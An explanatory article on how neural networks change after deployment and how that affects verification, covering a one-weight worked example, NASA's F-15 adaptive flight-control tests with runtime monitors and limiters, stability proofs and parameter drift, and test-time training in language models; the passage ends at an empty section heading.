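# How neural networks change after release, and what each kind of change does to verification

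## What can change in a released network, and what a verification result covers

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers produced by training. Training runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Once the errors fall below some threshold, the developer usually freezes the numbers and puts the network to use, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Keep Learning*.

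Many neural networks change after release. The developer may retrain the network on newer data or attach a new component, a user may connect it to a store of documents, and some systems keep adjusting their own parameters while in use. By then someone has tested the network and perhaps proved some of its properties. How much of that evidence still applies depends on what changed and how.

### Weights, topology and the gradient step

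Engineers call the adjustable numbers weights. A network consists of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often an S-shaped curve. The arrangement of units, layers and connections is the network's topology. In the common form that Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, describe, a layer of input units feeds one or more hidden layers, which feed a layer of outputs. (Researchers at NASA and Honeywell carried out that study with sponsorship from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA. It is not FAA policy.)

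Training also needs a learning rule, a procedure that turns an error into a change of weights. The usual one is gradient descent. It starts from a loss, a single number that measures how far the output lies from the target. For each weight it works out the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. One such move is a gradient step:

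new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, compare the method to a skier who takes the steepest way down. They note that small steps may approach the lowest point too slowly to be useful, while large ones can jump back and forth across it.

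The result of the descent also depends on its starting point. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues give the example of a single parameter whose error curve has a shallow valley and a deep one. The same learning rule can settle in either, depending on where it starts. Real networks have at least dozens of weights and usually many such valleys. Two runs of the same learning rule can therefore produce different networks, and testing one does not cover the other.

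### Five parts, any of which can change

A deployed system has weights, a topology, a learning rule, constraints and some outside knowledge.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new data, may change every weight in a network. Training for a new skill changes weights that the network already uses for old ones, so it can remove an earlier ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and several methods exist to limit it. A developer can also train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights unchanged.

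An adapter makes a small addition to a network's topology, but larger changes are possible. A developer can insert or remove a whole module, and some networks add units while they run. Wilkinson and colleagues list this growth as a separate hazard, because a network that keeps adding neurons may end up with more than the computer can process in the time available.

The learning rule includes the loss or reward used in training. Replacing the rule changes what the next round of training will do but leaves current outputs unchanged, so no test of current behaviour can detect the replacement.

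Constraints are limits on what the system may learn or do, such as a cap on a weight, a filter on outputs or a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Loosening one can change the system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Answers can also change when the system draws on outside knowledge and that knowledge changes. In retrieval, a program looks up documents at the time of a request and places them in the model's input. A system with persistent memory reads stored text or records from earlier sessions.

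Some changes in behaviour involve none of these parts. An aircraft controller may look up its settings in a table according to airspeed and temperature, and so respond differently in fast and slow flight. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptation, because engineers worked out every entry beforehand and could check each one. An adaptive system calculates its settings from how the flight is going, and can arrive at values that no engineer has examined.

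### What a test or a proof is about

Verification means checking, by test or proof, that a system meets a stated property. A property here is a precise statement about behaviour, such as "the output never exceeds 1 for these inputs". Validation means checking that the stated properties are the ones the system's use requires. Mackall and colleagues summarise verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product". These high-level definitions stay the same when a system contains AI, as Pullum points out in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, but verification and validation are hard to carry out.

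A fuel gauge shows what verifying a fixed network involves. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates trained a network to estimate the fuel in an aircraft's tanks from sensor readings, as a replacement for a very large lookup table. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the engineers tested the network on data it had not trained on. Because a network can behave strangely between test points, they also showed mathematically that its response there stayed within acceptable bounds. They then fixed the weights.

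In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu name two families of proof method for larger networks. Both check whether any input breaks the property. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) expresses this question as a logical formula with arithmetic in it, which a solver program then tries to satisfy. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses it as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In both, the weights enter the calculation as constants, so the proof covers only a network with those exact weights.

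A verification result applies to the released version, meaning the exact weights, structure, instructions and connected data that the developer tested and put into use. In aviation, Mackall and colleagues ask for a check that a finished network's weights do not change while being loaded into the aircraft's system. Wilkinson and colleagues want evidence that the updating mechanism is off, so that a fixed network cannot become adaptive by accident. Jacklin and colleagues write that the software standard the FAA then used required fielded software to behave as it did in testing. These requirements are sensible for a fuel gauge, but they come close to forbidding a network designed to change from doing so.

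Part of the obstacle is that a learned weight can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that nobody can show by review, test or conventional analysis that every requirement holds for all of them. The tester also may not know what output to expect, since no one observed the learning that produced the current state. Against part of this worry, Jacklin and colleagues cite the argument that adaptive software is deterministic, so it will do the same thing again if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs. This is true, but to use it for one particular aircraft, an engineer would need the network's entire learning history.

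The guide by Mackall and colleagues, one of the NASA studies on verifying adaptive networks in the early 2000s, concentrated on networks with fixed weights and left full treatment of networks that learn in operation to later work. Taylor, Darrah and Moats then wrote in *Verification and validation of neural networks* (2003) that traditional software assurance fails to account for systems that change after deployment. Mili, Jiang and colleagues, in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, attributed this failure to the fact that testing and proving rely on assumptions these systems do not meet.

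### When a change happens, and who starts it

Wilkinson and colleagues sort systems by when they adapt. A fully adaptive system changes continuously during operation, and a partially adaptive one only periodically. In the third kind, adaptation helps create the design and then stops, as with the fuel gauge. Online learning, which updates the weights as each new observation arrives, is fully adaptive.

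The main practical difference between periodic updates and online learning is whether there is time to test. With periodic updates, the developer has a definite version to examine before it goes live, whereas a version under online learning may last for a fraction of a second. Some designs fall in between. The example system that Wilkinson and colleagues analyse keeps a static configuration and adopts new settings only on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure.

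Jacklin and colleagues describe how continuous learning can go wrong when a controller performs well. Its commands barely change, so most of the variation left in the data is sensor noise, and the learning rule begins to fit that noise. Engineers can stop the learning at intervals or deliberately disturb the controls to generate useful data, but both remedies are hard to verify.

Changes also differ in whether the developer, a user or the system itself starts them. A developer who fine-tunes a model knows that a new version exists and can rerun the old tests. A user who rewrites an instruction or adds a folder of documents may never have heard of those tests. If the system updates itself, perhaps nobody knows at the time, so any check has to be in place beforehand. How often changes happen doesn't show who starts them, since a developer can send out updates every night and a system can modify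 itself just once.

### A network with one weight

A very small network is enough to show how easily a proof can stop applying. It has one input x, one weight w = 0.9 and one output y = w·x. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1 for any x between 0 and 1. The proof is that x is at most 1, so y is at most 0.9.

After release a new example arrives. At x = 0.5 the output ought to be 0.8. Nothing about the example looks dangerous, as both numbers lie well inside the limits. The network's output is 0.45, too low by 0.35. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(w·x − 0.8)². Its slope with respect to w is the error times the input, (0.45 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.175. With a learning rate of 1, the gradient step gives

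w = 0.9 − 1 × (−0.175) = 1.075

At x = 0.5 the output is now 0.5375, nearer the target, so the step succeeded as training. But at x = 1 the output is 1.075, and the property fails for every x above about 0.93.

A learning rate of 1 is large, but a smaller one would only delay the failure, because training on this example moves w towards 1.6, where the error is zero. With a rate of 0.5, the first step gives w = 0.9875 and the property narrowly holds. A second step on the same example takes w to about 1.064, and the property fails.

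Training an adapter instead of the original weight can also break the property. In the same example, w stays at 0.9 and the developer adds a second weight a, starting at zero, so that y = w·x + a·x. The same gradient step applied to a alone makes it 0.175, and the output at x = 1 is again 1.075. The old proof about the original network is still correct, but the combined system violates the property. The change is easy to reverse, though, because the developer can remove the adapter.

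Three questions are tangled together here, and they need different kinds of work.

The old property no longer holds, as redoing the one-line proof with the new weight shows. If the target had been 0.4, the step would have lowered w to 0.875 and the property would still hold, but the old proof would not have established this because it covered only w = 0.9. A more useful proof would show that the property holds for every w up to 1. It would stay valid through any update that keeps w at or below 1, which is the idea behind research on proven update regions.

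Whether the property is still the right one depends on what y represents. If y sets the opening of a valve and 1 means fully open, the limit is physical and an output of 1.075 is an error. If y is an estimate of fuel in tonnes and the operator has fitted a bigger tank since release, the limit of 1 is out of date, and the new example may be correct in giving 1.6 at x = 1. This is a matter for validation, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases and only someone who knows what the system is for can tell them apart.

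The violation appears only at inputs above 0.93, so it could go unnoticed for a long time if such inputs are rare. A retest at x = 0.5 would miss it and show an improvement. A runtime monitor, a separate program that monitors a running system and can limit it or switch it off, could catch the first output above 1 if somebody had set it to check for that.

*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, describes two monitors built for a simulated F-15 fighter with a learning network in its flight control. One is a novelty detector, which draws a boundary around data from normal flight and measures how far each new point falls outside it. Its readings rose to their highest levels after the researchers simulated a jammed control surface and, in another run, the loss of half an aileron. The other monitor tracks the network's learning by computing a Lyapunov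 function, a number that should keep falling as the network settles towards a stable state, so a rise is a warning.

In the one-weight network, the second kind of monitor would not have raised an alarm. The distance between w and its final value of 1.6 shrinks from 0.7 to 0.525 in the first step and keeps shrinking, so the learning is stable even though it is moving toward a worse violation. This is not a flaw in the F-15 monitor, which is meant to detect unstable learning. But stable learning and a safe output are separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

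Undoing the change is called rollback, a return to an earlier released version. It requires a stored copy of the old weight, and the switch can change the output abruptly. At x = 0.9, returning the weight from 1.075 to 0.9 immediately drops the output from about 0.97 to 0.81. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a sudden jump to a fallback value might upset an aircraft's controls. They add that where learning directly adjusts the controller's own settings, engineers may be unable to define any safe baseline to return to. Such controllers are most valuable when damage has changed how the aircraft flies, and settings that passed every test on the intact aircraft may then be of little use.

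## Weights that change in flight: NASA's F-15 experiments

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme set out to build a controller that keeps a damaged aircraft flyable by changing its own weights in flight. Engineers design an ordinary controller around an aircraft's known behaviour, with some allowance for error, and sudden damage can exceed that allowance. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep angle without a matching transfer of fuel. A table of settings worked out beforehand is simpler and easier to check than a learning controller, and Jacklin and colleagues prefer it wherever the operating conditions are known. They would reserve learning controllers for cases such as damage, where nobody can predict how the aircraft will behave.

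The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with canards, small extra surfaces ahead of the main wings. Computers, rather than a mechanical link, carried every command from the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, so engineers could simulate a failure in software without damaging the aircraft. NASA flew two generations of learning network on it, and later a revision of the second.

### The first generation: learning outside the control loop

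The first generation started from a network with fixed weights that supplied the aircraft's aerodynamic derivatives, numbers that give how strongly a force or turning effect changes when, for example, a control surface moves. The controller used these numbers to calculate its commands. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the original programme had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed until after the 1999 test flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the error in to see whether the new learning components could find it.

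The first of these components, an identification program, estimated the derivatives from flight data and flagged each estimate that passed its confidence tests. The second, a Dynamic Cell Structure network, then learned the differences between the flagged estimates and the fixed network's values, so that it could recall them when the aircraft returned to similar conditions. A Dynamic Cell Structure is a map of nodes joined by edges. As it learns, it moves the nodes, adjusts the strength of the edges, and can add more of both, so its topology changes along with its weights.

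This network learned during the summer 2003 flights, but the aircraft did not pass its output to the controller, an arrangement engineers call open loop. Instead, the aircraft recorded the output and radioed it to the ground.

The learning components found the error. During a 15-second automatic manoeuvre, the learning network's output matched the fixed network's for about four seconds, until the first flagged estimate arrived, and then diverged. The correction to the derivative that links nose angle to pitching effect was more than half the original value. Two manoeuvres gave almost the same correction, 0.0025 and 0.0024. Corrections to the vertical-force derivatives agreed less well, at 0.0017 and 0.0030 in one case.

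The evidence for better handling comes from simulation. Williams-Hayes averaged the flagged estimates, added them to a flight simulator and found that predicted pitch handling rose from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade on the military scale. This result supports the accuracy of the estimates, but it provides little evidence about an aircraft with the network connected, because the network's output would then change the flight and, through it, the data from which the network learns.

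### The second generation: weights in the control loop

NASA made that connection in early 2006, with a different network. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the controller. When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model calculates how an ideal aircraft would respond. Another program calculates the control-surface movements that should produce that response. A conventional error compensator corrects the remaining difference between the ideal and actual motion. The network adds a correction meant for errors too large for the rest of the controller to handle.

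The network was a sigma-pi, a type that normally multiplies its inputs together before weighting and adding them. NASA left out the multiplication to limit the number of weights. The version that flew computed three weighted sums, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw, the side-to-side movement of the nose. Each weight worked much like a gain, the multiplier that sets how strongly a controller reacts to a signal.

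Eighty times a second, the learning rule adjusted each weight W at the rate

W′ = −G(U·B + L·|U|·W)

The prime means "rate of change". U is the error signal, B is the input that the weight multiplies, and G is the learning gain. The first product, error times input, is the same slope that drove the one-weight network in the previous section. The second product pulls the weight back towards zero, and L sets how strongly. If the error and the input stayed constant, the two products would balance once the weight's size reached B/L.

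NASA gave each weight an upper and a lower limit. It also added dead zones to the learning rule, ranges of small error within which a weight did not change. Engineers flew a healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the widths of the dead zones to 120 percent of the errors they observed.

### Flights with a jammed tail surface

In one set of tests, software held the left stabilator still. The stabilators are the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one fixed, a pitch command has half its usual effect and also rolls the aircraft. In flight, moving the stick forwards and backwards produced more roll than pitch.

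Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with no failure, then with the failure, and finally with the failure while the network was learning. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Both gave the aircraft a 2 for fine tracking (holding an exact position) when there was no failure. The table shows their fine-tracking ratings with the stabilator locked at trim (its position for steady flight), two degrees from trim, and four degrees from trim.

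| Stabilator fixed at | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The ratings show no consistent improvement, partly because the pilots adapted too. Pilot A's rating for the first failure went from 5 to 3 between two flights without help from the network, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot had unconsciously begun to push the stick diagonally. This adaptation left less for the network to improve. The network did help in pilot A's run at two degrees, where the aircraft responded faster in pitch and the unwanted roll fell by about 30 percent.

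Pilot B fared worse. In two of three runs, the aircraft went into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, meaning the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's motion and kept it rolling back and forth.

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model and varied them one at a time. In the run at two degrees, a weight that fed the roll command into the pitch correction had reached 0.33. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal again but brought back unwanted pitching. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

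The learning rule could have made this second change itself, but even during the oscillation, the roll errors were too small to leave the dead zone. Engineers had chosen the dead zone to prevent needless learning on a healthy aircraft, but on the impaired aircraft it also blocked learning that the pilot needed.

### Flights with a destabilised aircraft

The network did better against a failure that made the whole aircraft less stable. The canards normally move with the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) to keep the aircraft close to neutral stability. Bosworth reports flights in which engineers applied a negative multiplier to this movement, reversing it, and strengthened the effect in steps. The aircraft was barely stable at a multiplier of −1.75 without learning, and the engineers had flown it as far as −1.5 with learning on.

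Engineers use two margins to measure how close a control loop is to instability. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At −1.5, it was 17.4 degrees without learning and 46.3 degrees with it. The low-frequency gain margin is how far the loop's overall gain can fall before the loop becomes unstable. It was 1.7 decibels (a drop of about 18 percent) without learning and 5.0 decibels (about 44 percent) with it.

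These large gains come from flight data, but the standard method for calculating the margins assumes a controller that does not change. Bosworth therefore fixed each weight at its average over the test manoeuvre, so the margins strictly apply only to that fixed version of the controller. Bosworth calls the choice of average weights somewhat arbitrary, though checks with weights from other moments suggested that it was reasonable.

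The real weights kept changing when the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one hit its limit. The aircraft now followed the reference model more closely, but the loop's gain had also risen, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and might eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule did not measure the margins, so it could keep improving accuracy while reducing them until oscillations began.

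### What a stability proof guarantees

Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the second-generation design's tracking error and weights stay bounded. The proof is easier to follow on a system with a single learned gain.

Let x be an error, such as the difference between the actual and the desired pitch rate. Without control it changes at the rate ax, so it grows if a is positive. The controller applies a correction u, and the gain k rises as long as there is an error:

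x′ = ax + u

u = −kx

k′ = γx²

Here γ is the learning gain. The designer does not know a. Any fixed k above a would make the error shrink, so choose some positive number m and call k* = a + m a sufficient gain. Then define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

This is a Lyapunov function. It is never negative, and it combines the distance of the error from zero with the distance of the gain from k*. Its rate of change is

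V′ = x·x′ + (k − k*)·k′/γ

V′ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x²

V′ = (a − k*)x² = −mx²

The changing gain k has cancelled out. V can never rise, so x and k stay bounded, and a little more work shows that x goes to zero. The controller does not need the values of a or k*, which appear only in the proof. Unlike a proof for a fixed network, this one covers every value k takes.

It does not limit how large the error becomes before it falls. In this system x² + (k − a)²/γ stays constant, so the peak error and final gain are easy to calculate. When a = 1 and the system starts at x = 1 and k = 0, a γ of 1 lets the error rise to 1.41, and the gain ends at 2.41. With γ = 0.01 the error reaches about 10. With γ = 100 the error hardly rises, but the gain ends at about 11.

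All three cases satisfy the proof. The equations contain no structural limits, so an aircraft that broke up on the way to zero error would satisfy it too. Slow learning is hardly an option in an emergency, because a learning controller may have to become useful within a few seconds, as Jacklin and colleagues point out.

### Noise, drift and the usual repairs

The proof also assumes that the sensor measures x exactly. Suppose that it reads x + n instead, where n is random noise around zero, unrelated to x, with an average square of s². The learning rule squares the reading, so on average

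k′ = γ(x² + s²)

Even when the true error is zero, the gain now rises by γs² every second. With γ = 1 and s = 0.1, it rises by 36 in an hour. It can never fall, because a square is never negative. Control engineers call this rise parameter drift. In the proof, the noise adds (k − k*)s² to the average of V′. Once k is above k* and x is small, that average is positive and the guarantee no longer holds.

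A high gain is dangerous in a real aircraft because corrections arrive late. By the time a strong correction takes effect, the error may have changed direction, and the correction then makes it worse.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes a related failure in the second-generation F-15 controller. Signals took four to five cycles, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to travel between the network and the flight computer, and this delay caused errors that learning could not remove. One of the network's inputs was also closely tied to the learning signal and usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight in one direction, much as x² does in the small example. The growing weight eventually caused oscillations, which produced larger errors and made the weight grow faster, even after the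 pilot stopped moving the stick.

Several repairs exist, each with a cost. A dead zone wider than the noise stops the drift, but leaves real errors of the same size uncorrected, as in pilot B's roll oscillation. A hard limit on k works only if the designer knows that a sufficient gain lies below it. Another repair is a leak, which steadily pulls the gain back:

k′ = γx² − σk

With noise alone, k now settles at γs²/σ. If that value is below a, the controller slowly loses, during quiet flight, the gain it needs, and the error returns. The second product in NASA's learning rule is a kind of leak that works only while there is an error. Engineers can also lower the learning gain when the inputs are large. With a dead zone or a leak, they can usually prove only the weaker result that the error stays within some band around zero.

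Burken and colleagues used several of these repairs in a revised controller. They removed the troublesome input, gave each axis a single dead zone (two degrees per second for roll), added a leak that acts all the time, and reduced the learning gain during large commands. With the left stabilator jammed at trim, the average fine-tracking rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the second-generation network and 3 with the revised one. In banking manoeuvres, the largest roll error fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with the revised network.

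The revision clearly helped, but the team changed several things at once, so the flights can't show which change mattered most. Burken and colleagues also note that definitive pilot ratings would need more data.

### Limits outside the network

The learning software ran on a single processor, with no backup to catch a fault. The main fear was a hardover, a command that drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme position and holds it there. The flight computers therefore used runtime monitors that could disengage the network in flight and return the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

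One monitor checked some 20 conditions, such as altitude, roll rate and acceleration, and disengaged the network when any of them left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g (six times normal gravity), too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. Larson and colleagues then added a floating limiter, which places a slowly moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move, but a command that keeps going in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command and signals the network to stop learning. If the limiting lasts more than a fraction of a second, the limiter disengages the network. With the limiter, the same simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

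The team tested the limiter by inserting a simulated hardover at each half second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They wanted the load on the airframe to stay within 80 percent of its design limit, and they did not fly conditions that failed this test unless further analysis cleared them.

When Wilkinson and colleagues applied conventional software-assurance objectives to adaptive controllers, they ran into the problem that nobody can check every value a weight might learn. The limiter partly avoids this problem because engineers can instead check a fixed piece of code that restricts the command whatever the weights are. This protects the airframe from violent commands, but a moderate correction can stay inside the window and still be harmful.

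The limiter's settings also depended on the type and size of the failure, which the engineers knew because they had chosen the failure. They would not have that information about real damage.

The pilot could also switch between prepared configurations from a cockpit display. Each configuration had a file that set its learning gains, dead zones and weight limits, so engineers could change how the network learned without rebuilding the software. However, each new file created a new version to verify. Engineers used new files to fix some of the faults found in testing, then repeated a selected part of the tests.

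### Checking the data and the output

Researchers also built tools to judge whether the network was learning from sound data and producing reliable corrections. Liu and colleagues' novelty detector checks the network's input data and flags any that fall outside a boundary drawn around data from normal flight. The boundary is the smallest sphere that encloses the normal data, after a mathematical transformation that lets it follow an irregular shape. The method needs no examples of failures, which suits a system meant for unforeseen damage. In the F-15 simulator, 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight were enough to draw the boundary.

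The right response to an alarm is less clear. Liu and colleagues propose using the detector as a filter to keep abnormal data out of the network. The network should ignore abnormal data from a faulty sensor, but it has to learn from abnormal data caused by damage to the aircraft. The detector measures only how unusual the data are, so something else has to identify the cause before the data can be filtered safely.

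Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a tool to measure confidence in the second-generation network's output. It treats the weights as uncertain, calculates how that uncertainty affects the output and places an error band around the network's correction. Engineers also call this kind of measure a validity index. In a simulated canard failure, the band was narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. A monitor could treat a wide band as a reason to distrust the correction. A narrow band is weaker evidence for trusting it, because the network can settle firmly on a correction that makes the aircraft handle badly.

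The simulations by Gupta and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the choice of failure. They found that the network reduced the initial jolt from some canard failures but made no visible difference to how the aircraft then responded to the pilot. They concluded that the network should not affect handling. That may well be right for the failures they simulated, but the oscillations in flight occurred with a jammed stabilator.

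Engineers at Delft University of Technology have since flight-tested a different kind of learning controller on an aircraft in CS-25, the European certification category for large aeroplanes. Like NASA's first generation, it estimates a model of the aircraft from flight data, though this model is simple and holds only near the current conditions. It then controls how fast the aircraft rotates using reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to reduce a long-run penalty. The engineers believed this was the first flight demonstration of an automatic flight controller based on online reinforcement learning.

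## Weights that change while a language model reads: test-time training

The learning network on NASA's F-15 had 23 weights. Researchers have since built language models that adjust millions of weights while reading a document, a technique called test-time training. "Test time" means any time a trained model is in use, whether or not anyone is testing it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the technique as updating a model's weights during deployment in response to the current query or session, without a separate training phase beforehand.

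The weights of the best-known language models do not normally change as the models read. A chatbot that seems to remember a user has persistent memory but frozen weights, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

### Why some developers want models that keep learning

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep gaining skills after release, a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as choosing clips from a transcript. Their first attempts were passable, but he could not coach them the way he coached his human editors. A model could learn his taste during a session but lost it by the next.

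Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student gets one try. The teacher then sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes, but notes are all a user can give a language model. Patel had seen notes fail even in programming, where the coding assistant Claude Code condenses long sessions into summaries. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

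Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took a similar view when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. People lack a huge amount of knowledge, he said, and "rely on continual learning" instead. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that a developer would release to learn programming or medicine on the job. A test before release would then examine the student only as it was before that learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with two researchers in the field, contains the more general argument that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every learned approximation of it needs continuous updating.

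Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is less sure that AI needs this ability. He told Patel in February 2026 that broad training, plus what a model learns from the text in front of it (its context), "may just be enough" for the very powerful systems he expects. A million tokens (words or pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei's main evidence was programming, where few users complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code serves as a written memory. Amodei replied that this supported his view, because the model had learned from its context what a new engineer might take six months to learn. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* supports his side with an analogy to aeroplanes, which engineers built without working out how to flap wings.

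If people can write down what an employee learns, developers can supply it to the model as more text and leave the weights alone, so earlier proofs about the weights stay valid. If much of it is hard to put into words, like how to play the saxophone, the weights probably have to change.

The same people also disagree about how hard continual learning is. Amodei saw "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas said in December 2025 that it would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*. That month Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. A 2026 product could fit both forecasts if it learned well enough to satisfy Douglas but not as well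 as a human.

Two replies to Patel's original essay question his reasons for expecting a long wait. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that the wait would be over by the end of 2028, because he expects AI programmers to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thinks current models differ from people in degree, judging their own work less reliably and learning less from each example. Experts still disagree. In a small survey of safety researchers for *Perspectives on continual learning*, the highest and lowest answers to each of the three forecasting questions were 70 percentage points apart.

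### Storing text in a weight

Test-time training starts from a trained network and treats some of its weights as fast weights, which the network updates while it processes an input. The fast weights serve as a memory. The network turns each piece of text into a key, which identifies what to look up, and a value, the content to store under that key. Later it sends a query through the fast weights and gets back something close to the value stored under a similar key.

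Suppose the memory is a single fast weight W and its prediction for a key k is Wk. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(Wk − v)², where v is the value. Its slope with respect to W is (Wk − v)k. Start from W = 0, with key 1, value 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first update gives

W = 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 2) × 1 = 1

and a second update on the same pair gives

W = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 2) × 1 = 1.5

A query of 1 now returns 1.5 instead of 0. Further updates give 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Each update is an ordinary gradient step, as in the one-weight network at the start, except that the network made both the key and the target value from the text it was reading.

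### How In-Place Test-Time Training works

Many earlier designs needed special layers and a model trained from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training*, by Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University (2026), instead reuses a part that language models already have.

A typical language model has dozens of layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The second, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. Two tables of weights in the MLP expand the list of numbers that represents the token, and a third, the down-projection, reduces the list to its original length. Feng and colleagues let only the down-projection in every sixth layer change while the model reads, and keep all other weights fixed.

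That still leaves about 50 million fast weights, or about 3 percent of the total, in the paper's 1.5-billion-weight model, which was trained from scratch. Four of its 24 layers adapt, and the down-projection in each has 2,048 × 6,144 entries, about 12.6 million.

The update works through the text in chunks. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens gave the best results in a trial with a 1.7-billion-weight model. For each chunk, the model

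1. processes the chunk with the fast weights as they stand;
2. computes an update from that chunk;
3. adds the update to the fast weights before starting the next chunk.

At the end of the document, the program resets the fast weights to their trained values, so nothing carries over to the next document.

The objective also differs from that of earlier work, which usually trains the memory to reconstruct what the model has just read by taking the key and the value from the same token. A language model has to predict the next token, so Feng and colleagues build the value from a learned mixture of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. These later tokens cannot leak into the model's predictions for that chunk, because the update takes effect only after the model has finished the chunk.

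Suppose a long contract names a supplier as "Kestrel Marine", and the word "Kestrel" appears again hundreds of pages later. The new objective stores "Marine" under "Kestrel", which helps the model predict the next word more than storing "Kestrel" under itself, as reconstruction would have done.

Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model with a single layer. Let *a* be the similarity between the network's internal activity at the two occurrences of "Kestrel". Let c² be the smallest squared length of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token), ε the largest overlap between two different embeddings, and η the learning rate. On average, the update raises the correct next token's score by at least η·c²·*a* and changes any other token's score by at most η·ε·*a*. If c² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the correct token's score rises by at least a hundred times as much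 as any other token's score can change. With reconstruction, the correct token's score also changes by at most η·ε·*a*.

The proof assumes that unrelated text cancels out on average, and its result also holds only on average. It explains why the memory should help, but a particular document could still change the weights in an unhelpful way.

Feng and colleagues also replace the squared error with the negative of the product of prediction and value, which is −Wkv in the one-weight example. The slope of this loss is −kv, or −2, whatever W is. Each update therefore adds 1, and W goes 1, 2, 3 and so on, past the value of 2 it was supposed to store. The practical advantage is that an update does not depend on the current value of W, so a computer can calculate the updates for all the chunks in a layer at the same time and then add them up in order.

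However, nothing in the rule limits how far the updates can accumulate, as with the drifting gain in the previous section. When evaluating their main model, Feng and colleagues therefore capped the size of each chunk's update, scaling down any that exceeded the cap. This limits how much each chunk can add but not the total, although they write that it keeps the accumulated updates from growing without bound. A document of 131,072 tokens contains 128 chunks of 1,024, so the total change can reach 128 times the cap, and a longer document can increase it further.

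### What the experiments measured

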